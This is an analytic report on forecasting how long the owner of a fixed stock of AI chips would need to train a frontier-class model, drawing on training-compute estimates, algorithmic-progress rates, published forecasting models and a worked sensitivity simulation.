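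|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and duration |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, duration and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
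| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Company statements |

Some important models have no numerical estimate of training compute. Epoch AI judged only that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

There seems to be no well-supported public estimate of training compute for any of the leading closed models of 2026, and in July Grok 4 still had the largest estimate in Epoch AI's records. A forecaster can use a past model as a fixed bar, but has to extrapolate if the bar moves with the frontier. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. An owner starting then would need about 1.5 million H100e to catch up, compared with 200,000 when Grok 4 came out.

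### The best model may not be the largest

That extrapolation follows the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, probably took less compute to train.

The explanation is a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model with only $20 million of pretraining could perform similarly after the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and applying the methods to a model as large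 as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, experiments and data, so it applied them to a smaller one.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An owner who planned only for GPT-5's final run would leave out much of the compute needed for the research behind it.

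*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-5's training compute was around a fifth of Grok 4's, or about 10^26 FLOP. If that is right and GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5, the table's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is too low. The implausibly low utilisation that this figure implied for OpenAI's chips also suggests it is too low.

A moving bar depends heavily on its starting point. If the bar starts from GPT-5 and also grows fivefold a year, it reaches 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in October 2026, and an owner needs about 260,000 H100e to catch up, rather than 1.5 million. Even fivefold growth may be too fast for the best models, since most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

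Epoch AI did not expect this to last. In September 2025, it argued that post-training would soon take up too much of total training compute to keep growing so quickly, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of growth. A return to that pattern would bring the two versions of the moving bar closer together.

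### From a capability score to a compute requirement

If a capability score defines "frontier-class", a single benchmark is a poor measure because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by using a method from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

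**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 2.09, Grok 4 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The published index uses the same method but different units.

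Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability score is C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimate k from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so that b stays constant within each family. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. They then use k to calculate b from each model's score and compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

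The forecaster can now start from a reference model with compute F₀ and capability C₀, and calculate what a model with capability C would need t years later. If Δb is the yearly rise in b, then

**F = F₀ × e^((C − C₀ − Δb × t) / k)**

If the bar is GPT-5's score and the reference is GPT-4, the gap is 1.05, so with GPT-4's methods the owner would need 518 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. Better methods over the 2.4 years between the two releases reduce this about 70-fold, to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The company with 100,000 H100e could do that in 52 days if it used the whole stock at 35% utilisation. GPT-5's actual compute was perhaps 10^26 FLOP. The match is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because Ho and colleagues included GPT-5 among the models they used to fit the scale.

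The values of k and Δb have to come from the same fit. The three Llama generations give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, but a fit with a low k also gives faster progress, so the errors partly cancel. With each generation's own pair of values, the answer stays between 4.4 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. Combining the lowest k with the older estimate of threefold progress a year would give almost 10^28, nearly a hundred times too high.

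The estimate also depends on the reference model. Matching GPT-5's score with Grok 4's methods would take 2.3 times Grok 4's compute, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than ten times what GPT-5 probably used. Grok 4 came out only a month before GPT-5, so progress in methods over time explains little of this gap. OpenAI evidently had better methods or data than xAI, at least for these benchmarks. A forecaster should choose a reference model whose methods the chips' owner could plausibly match.

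Models with the same overall score can also differ in what they do well. Claude models do better on a major coding test than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that involves images. If the owner needs a model for programming, a bar based on coding tests would be better.

The same estimates suggest that an owner with a fixed stock might fall behind. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. With compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 a year. An owner who repeated a run of the same size each year would therefore fall behind by about five and a half months of frontier progress every year. But the estimates for constant compute range from 0.1 to 0.5, so the owner could almost keep up or fall behind much faster.

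### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate, about threefold a year. The study uses a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. It assumes that each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year, and estimates how quickly. If both became 1.7 times as effective each year, the compute needed for a given loss would fall about threefold, because compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

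That study covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 makes that hard to believe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's researchers, accepts a critic's point that this assumption could bias the result substantially.

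*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on threefold to fourfold progress: Epoch AI's figure, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of prices. These sources support one another less than they seem to, because the study of prices measures the cost of using a model, which can fall even if the cost of training one doesn't change.

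For more recent models, Ho and colleagues' formula gives a central estimate of sixfold progress a year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The three Llama generations separately give fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and their 95% intervals together run from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from single families, the estimate of yearly progress fell to 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This lower estimate is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gain from better methods is counted as a gain from compute.

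The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the lead author of the draft treaty discussed earlier. Scher took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, he found the first model to reach it and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He used a line through these models to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and the average, using weights he chose, was 57-fold.

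The results for single levels run from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments on Scher's full analysis suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, caused the high average. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The remaining disagreement was small. Scher predicted that the compute needed for one score would fall 20-fold in the following year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

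The table applies each rate to the example company, assuming it waits a year and then uses its whole stock to match Grok 4's capability. Without any progress, the run would take 165 days.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Reported range | Run time after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025), k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 | 61 days |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 55 days |
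| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 | 1 to 50 | 28 days |
| Epoch AI essay, author's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 17 days |
| Scher, median across levels | 16 | Not given | 10 days |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 8 days |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | Not given | 3 days |

The ranges for the two guesses are 80% intervals.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. The 2024 study is closer to measuring progress at the frontier, meaning the gains that better methods bring to the most advanced models. Catching up is usually easier, because followers can learn from the leaders.

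Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one way to reach a given level of ability with less compute. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, although developers often do not say which models are distilled. Including them changed the estimate only slightly, from sixfold to fivefold. Scher includes them because developers following the frontier will normally use whatever models exist.

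Reasoning models raise recent estimates further. The Epoch AI essay credits the first of them with a gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks. Spread over two years, one such gain would make threefold annual progress look like more than ninefold. Scher tests reasoning models at their highest setting, so some of the gain comes from using more compute on each answer. His compute figures also mostly exclude post-training, though he thinks it used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models.

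Much of the rest may come from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient. According to the essay, design changes are unlikely to explain such a large gain. Developers now also filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialists to write more.

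Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. The essay cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from two innovations. A developer whose runs keep growing would then record efficiency gains every year without inventing anything. An owner with a fixed stock would not get this part of the measured progress, because it soon reaches the largest run its chips can handle. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating over five more orders of magnitude.

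Scher's method is also likely to overstate progress when compute estimates are noisy. It selects the models that seem to have used the least compute, and Epoch AI will have underestimated the compute of some of them. Scher found and corrected several such errors, which had raised an early version of his result to about 200-fold.

### Whether the owner gets this progress free

The owner of a fixed stock of chips can read published research and use open models (those whose developers release the trained parameters) to generate training data. Generating the data takes chip time, but the owner does not have to run most of the experiments that produced the published methods.

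The owner still has to test borrowed methods, as Reflection did, and small tests can mislead. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers would never have made most past improvements without ever-cheaper computing for trial and error. If only one owner's stock is fixed, other developers can keep paying for those trials, but a worldwide freeze would make this harder.

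The owner also depends on what others choose to share. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that developers cut off from better chips could train models that match the frontier of two to three years earlier, if better methods remained widely available. It noted that some leading laboratories had already begun to withhold information. Developers can also lose access to closed models, as when Anthropic reportedly stopped OpenAI's employees from using Claude.

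The right rate therefore depends on the owner's situation. If the owner has access to papers and open models, and others have already passed the bar, about sixfold a year seems a reasonable central assumption, with a range from twofold to twentyfold. Across that range, matching Grok 4 after a year's wait would take between 8 and 83 days. For a bar that no open model has reached, threefold is safer. An owner cut off from outside research could still use everything it had already downloaded, but further progress would have to come from its own experiments, which might yield anything from no gain to a threefold gain each year.

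Experiments use chips that could otherwise be used for the final run. Forecasters who assign the whole stock to the final run and also assume that the owner invents better methods are counting the same chips twice. The choice of rate also affects whether the owner should start immediately or wait.

### Open models as a check

The time open models take to match closed ones is a rough guide to how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that frontier capabilities reach open models small enough for a personal computer in less than a year. If the same holds for larger models, it is somewhat doubtful that a well-equipped developer with full access to open research would need five years to match today's frontier.

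The lag between a leading model and an open model that matches it does not show how much compute the open model used. An open model that catches up after a year may have used a sixth of the compute, which would mean the requirement had fallen sixfold. If it used the same compute, methods may not have improved, and its developer may have caught up later only because it got its chips later. The lag also includes time spent deciding, preparing and testing. A small model does not necessarily mean a small training run, because training a tenth of the parameters on ten times as much text takes the same number of FLOP.

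DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model from September 2025, reached a level on Scher's index that Grok 4 had reached 12 weeks earlier, but used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 130 times less than Grok 4. Even if better methods cut the compute needed 57-fold a year, they would cut it only about 2.5-fold in 12 weeks. Most of the difference must have other causes, such as inefficient training at xAI, DeepSeek's use of other models' outputs, benchmarks that miss some of Grok 4's abilities, or errors in the compute estimates. Grok 4's figure also includes a large amount of post-training, which the estimates for many other models leave out.

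The example company could do 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in about 30 hours. If it had DeepSeek's methods and data and needed only to match that score, nearly all the time to model would go into preparation before the final run and testing after it.

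## Published models that turn limited compute into a delay

Four published models combine several of these inputs, although none directly estimates when the owner of a fixed stock of chips could finish a frontier-class model. One estimates how much later AI milestones would arrive if computing power grew more slowly. Another estimates how long a small stock of chips outside an international agreement would take to produce superintelligence. The third estimates the size of the largest training run the US government could organise by the end of 2027, and the fourth forecasts how many large models developers will train.

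### Slower growth in computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human would need for software tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers' computing power also grew exponentially in those years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ask what would happen to the growth in time horizons if the growth in computing power slowed.

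It uses two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the quality of training methods, and E is the compute used for experiments. The first equation treats better methods as equivalent to more training compute. In the second, methods improve faster when researchers run more experiments. The exponent λ sets how much the extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

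If experiments grow at a steady rate, methods eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, as long as each 1% increase in A × C lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. If the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and his co-authors tested the first equation on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained with an inefficient ratio of data to parameters. The slope was 0.454, so doubling the time horizon with unchanged methods takes 4.6 times the compute. An owner using Grok 4's methods would need about 760 days to reach twice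 Grok 4's time horizon, compared with 165 days to match it.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing up to 2030 and assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute starts to grow more slowly in about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

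The delay depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The data show some sign that extra compute helps less at the top end. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the second equation had a much smaller effect. Halving compute growth then slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model's weakest assumption is that experiments alone determine how fast methods improve. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, so the historical data would look much the same if methods had improved for some other reason. The tests on Llama and Qwen do not settle this, because methods are constant within each family. According to the paper, the model also stops working in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that a shortage of chips no longer limits progress.

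Someone might conclude from the proportional rule that progress in methods would end on the day compute stopped growing. But the rule holds only after progress has settled at its long-run rate. That takes months when compute is growing fast, and much longer when it is constant. Solving the second equation with constant experiments gives

**A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)**

where g is the rate of progress when growth stops. The paper estimates that methods have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year, so g is about 1.25. If β is 1, methods improve 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze and 13.5-fold over ten years. A year's wait would cut the 165-day run to 73 days, compared with 47 if progress had continued at 3.5-fold.

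The paper gives a value for λ/β but not for β itself, which matters over long periods. The ten-year gain would be 53-fold if β were 0.5 and fivefold if it were 2. The calculation suits a worldwide freeze better than a freeze on one owner. It also assumes that experiments continue at their previous scale, so an isolated owner with far fewer chips would make slower progress.

### A small stock outside an agreement

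*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The project presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario.

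One branch covers the case in which China keeps some chips outside the agreement and uses them for a secret project. The model uses the number of those chips and whatever methods the project can learn from public research to estimate how quickly the project could develop better AI. The authors' main reasoning, given in replies to readers, is that computing power drives progress and the secret project would have very little of it. In this branch, the project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

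The world total is plausible if current growth continues. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million by December 2027, with growth of 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach 225 million by December 2028.

Published figures for the secret project's share differ by more than a factor of ten. The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, and readers quote its median as 1.5 million H100e. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unlocated. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. The next table converts these figures to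 a common base and shows how long each stock would take to match Grok 4's training compute.

| Figure | Share of 200 million H100e | Stock (H100e) | Run time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 83 days |
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 33 days |
| Quoted median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 11 days |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 6 days |
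| Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million | 6 days |

Alexander's 1.5% is therefore close to the top of the range, not a central estimate. The branch uses a third of the quoted median. The authors have said the median does not yet allow for detection, which may explain part of the difference, or they may have chosen a smaller project for the story.

The delays are also hard to reconcile. Alexander writes that the remaining 1.5% would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. A reader who worked through the branch concluded that the secret project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the agreement takes full effect in 2030. If both figures come from the same model, a stock six times as large shortens the delay by only a few years.

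An intelligence explosion is much harder to achieve than a frontier-class model. With 500,000 H100e, the project could match Grok 4's training compute in about a month, so the estimate of "north of a decade" is weak evidence of how soon it could train a model of that class.

Matching the frontier of 2029 would take much longer. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year after Grok 4, they reach about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2029. At 35% utilisation, 500,000 H100e would need 25 years for a run of that size. The formulas show that better methods shorten this considerably, whether a developer waits for them before starting or adopts them during the run.

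| Progress in methods available to the project | Adopts improvements during the run | Waits, then keeps one method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 25 years |
| 1.7-fold a year | 4.9 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |

These times are for a project that starts from nothing. A country that signed such an agreement in 2029 would probably already have models close to the frontier, and copying a finished model takes no training.

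### Objections to the Plan A estimate

The reader who calculated the 2043 and 2044 dates asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do what the leading developers would have done in one. The AI Futures Project replied that the secret project would have far fewer chips. *AI 2027* projects that each of the largest developers will have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027. The same share of 200 million H100e would be 30 to 40 million, or 60 to 80 times the secret project's stock. If research slowed in proportion to computing, one year of work would take 60 to 80 years. A 14-year delay assumes that research slows much less, which is reasonable if extra experiments have diminishing returns or if public research helps.

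The same reader pointed out that Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so the secret project would learn almost every new method. Plan A accepts that methods will spread, but would have regulators steer developers towards larger training runs and away from new methods, because a secret project can copy a method but not a data centre. Publication also gives companies less reason to invest in new methods, since competitors could use them immediately.

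Another reader doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than half. He expected companies to publish too little detail, and regulators to be too slow and distracted to stop small improvements from accumulating. If progress normally runs at threefold a year, half that rate on a log scale is about 1.7-fold, and the project would match the 2029 frontier in five to seven years, as the table's middle row shows. The delay depends more on how well the regulation works than on the exact number of chips. With 1.7-fold progress, doubling the stock to one million H100e would shorten the 4.9 years by only about 1.2 years.

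Another objection is that somebody might discover a much more efficient kind of AI, perhaps one that works more like the brain and needs only modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then not prevent superintelligence. One reply is an estimate that around 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, which would make such a discovery by a small group unlikely. Another is that people have long been thinking about brain-like designs without success.

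Neither argument rules out a breakthrough, but a forecaster can treat one as a separate scenario with a small probability and a very short run time. Raising the average rate of progress instead would distort the forecast in every scenario without a breakthrough.

Chip failures would lengthen the delay. The reader who doubted the regulators also understood that most AI chips fail after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If chips last five years on average and fail at a constant rate, the 4.9-year case becomes 6.5 years and the 3.1-year case becomes 3.5. Without any progress in methods, the project would never match the 2029 frontier. After 14 years, only about 6% of its chips would still work.

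How much a secret stock matters also depends on whether others are building AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, considered a world that had dismantled its chip industry instead of adopting Plan A. He thought a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A, but might gain a real advantage if nobody else was building AI. He imagined the project improving its methods 10- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040, or about 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. This is an informal guess, but it is one of the few published figures for how fast an isolated owner might progress. His covert project also has about as many chips as the example company.

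### A national project's largest run

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, reverse the usual calculation by fixing the length of the training run at 100 days and solving for compute. They estimate that by the end of 2027 a US national project could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

The first of two estimates of the project's computing power starts from spending. At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.8% of US economic output, and the same share today would be $244 billion a year. The estimate assumes three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware and chip performance per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, the chips would deliver 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

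The second method extrapolates Nvidia's revenue and the US share of world computing. It gives 27 million H100e, which by the paper's estimate could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Assuming the first method's utilisation and precision, the same chips would do only 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the headline figure.

Both results generously assume that chips run at 40% of their 8-bit peak, equivalent to 80% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak. If utilisation were 35% of the 16-bit peak, the figure used for the example company, 27 million H100e would perform 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the headline figure.

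The electricity estimate also looks too low. Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, or 274 watts each, while the Blackwells at Abilene need 809 watts per H100e before cooling. Berg and Ho allow for the efficiency that chips will gain by 2027, but their inputs also include the 40% utilisation, and they may have multiplied the power by 0.4. If so, the chips' full demand would be 18.5 GW, and 7.4 GW would be too low because a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic usually draws much more than 40% of its full power.

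They consider power a smaller obstacle than chips because the government could give the project priority. The country already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, enough to cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. With chips like Abilene's, 7.4 GW would support about 9 million H100e, which could do 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at the lower utilisation. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, so a national project limited to 7.4 GW might barely exceed the existing trend.

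By autumn 2026, chip supply was ahead of Berg and Ho's estimate. The world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million brings the total to 43 million, without counting any new Google chips. If the five largest US cloud companies keep their 71% share, they will own about 30 million by the end of the year, which is more than Berg and Ho expected the whole project to have a year later. Some of those chips, however, are outside the United States.

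Putting that many chips in one place would be harder. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e in June 2026. If the largest data centre keeps doubling in capacity every seven months, it will have about 7 million by the end of 2027, a quarter of what the project would need. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case, so a project that could train across several sites would find it easier.

The original estimate put a national project about two years ahead of ordinary development. With fivefold growth, even the full 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be only about 15 months ahead. Berg and Ho also point out that very large runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available. Their calculation leaves out this preparation, the effect of such large purchases on chip prices, and the chance that a war over Taiwan would cut off supplies.

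Their most useful result for a fixed stock may be a footnote's remark that combining the country's computing under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five, even without new chips. On the current trend, frontier training compute takes about a year to grow that much. A forecaster who is unsure whether several owners would pool their chips should therefore make a separate forecast for each case, because an average would describe neither case.

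### Dividing a total among several runs

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds up to 2028. Converting total compute into a number of models requires dividing it among training runs of different sizes. A forecast for a fixed stock of chips requires the same step if the owner wants more than one model.

A forecast of how many models will pass a compute threshold is a poor guide to how large the biggest one will be. If the company with 100,000 H100e uses all of them for training runs for a year, it gets 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If each run uses half of what remains, the first four get 5.5, 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so three exceed 10^26 and one exceeds Grok 4's training compute. If the company instead divides the year equally among four runs, each gets 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so all four exceed 10^26 but none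 matches Grok 4.

Epoch AI instead extrapolates the number of notable models already released at each level of compute. Its projections probably miss many models well below the frontier, because developers are less likely to document them and they are less likely to count as notable, but this matters little for the largest models. The bigger limitation is that forecasters can't use a trend in past releases to estimate what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, whereas they can if they divide total compute among models, by holding that total constant.

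The weak point of that approach is its assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute as they have in the past, since an owner who expects no more chips has a strong reason to change the split. Kumar and Manning also warn that they may overestimate the number of regulated models, because US and European rules would not apply to, for example, a model trained and released only in China. This caveat matters to regulators, but a capability forecast should include such a model.

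### How the four models compare

| Model | What it holds fixed | What it calculates | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | The ratio between growth in compute and growth in time horizon | When AI reaches a given time horizon | Growth in research and training compute |
| AI Futures Project | The secret stock, apart from any losses | When a secret project reaches superintelligence | Progress in methods that the project can use |
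| Berg and Ho | A run length of 100 days | The largest run possible by the end of 2027 | The number of chips and their utilisation |
| Kumar and Manning | The way developers divide compute among runs | The number of models above a threshold | Total compute and how evenly developers divide it |

Only the AI Futures Project starts from a stock that cannot grow, so its model is the closest to the question here. A forecaster could keep its structure and replace superintelligence with a frontier-class model as the target. The main difficulty would then be estimating how fast methods improve, on which the models differ. Whitfill and colleagues tie this rate to experimental compute and exclude an intelligence explosion, which the AI Futures Project expects. Berg and Ho don't need the rate because they calculate the size of a training run, not the capabilities of the resulting model.

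An isolated owner's progress should also slow over time, as in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, so access to outside research can greatly change the date. If the example company waited three years before training a model to match Grok 4, sixfold yearly progress from outside would cut the run from 165 days to less than one. With Kokotajlo's yearly progress of 1.3- to 1.6-fold, the run would still take 40 to 75 days.

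## A worked simulation and its sensitivity analysis

The basic division, unlike the four published models, can give a date for a frontier-class model once each input has a range. The illustrative inputs below are broadly in line with the evidence in the sections on inventories, construction, training records and trends, but they don't describe a real owner. A forecast for a real owner would need its own range for every input.

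### The model in steps

1. Start on 1 January 2027 with a stock of 100,000 H100e, which has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second.
2. Multiply by 35% utilisation, which leaves 3.5 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second.
3. Multiply by a final-run share of 50%. The final run then gets 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 1.5 × 10^24 a day.
4. Set the bar at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
5. Multiply the bar by an algorithmic adjustment, which is 1 if the owner's methods are as good as the bar assumes, 2 if the owner needs twice the compute and 0.5 if it needs half.
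6. Divide the result of step 5 by the result of step 3. The run time is 331 days.
7. Add a fixed 165 days for preparation, ramp and final testing. The time to model is 496 days, and the owner finishes on 11 May 2028.

The 165 days in the last step match the 165-day run in earlier examples only by coincidence.

A frontier-class model here is one that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods of January 2027. If the owner only had to match Grok 4's abilities, 18 months of progress in training methods after Grok 4, at threefold a year, would cut the training run to 64 days and bring the finish forward to August 2027.

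### Combining the ranges

Each of the five inputs gets a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that a forecaster knows to within a factor. A range of "a factor of 3" for the bar means a 5% chance that the true value is more than three times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a third of the median.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications and divisions in the steps above into additions and subtractions. If the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are always 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so that constant cancels out and the factors combine directly:

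**(ln F)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² = 2.445**

The square root of 2.445 is 1.564, so the run-time factor F is e^1.564, or about 4.8. Each input's share of the variance is its squared logarithm divided by 2.445.

| Input | Median | Factor either way | 90% range | (ln factor)² | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.207 | 49% |
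| Final-run share | 50% | 2 | 25% to 100% | 0.480 | 20% |
| Algorithmic adjustment | 1 | 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.480 | 20% |
| Stock | 100,000 H100e | 1.5 | 67,000 to 150,000 | 0.164 | 7% |
| Utilisation | 35% | 1.4 | 25% to 49% | 0.113 | 5% |

The run time therefore has a 90% range of 69 to 1,580 days. Adding the fixed 165 days gives the owner a finish date of August 2027 at the 5th percentile, May 2028 at the median and October 2031 at the 95th percentile. The 5th percentile date is less than nine months before the median and the 95th is more than three years after it, because dividing the median run time by 4.8 removes far fewer days than multiplying it by 4.8 adds.

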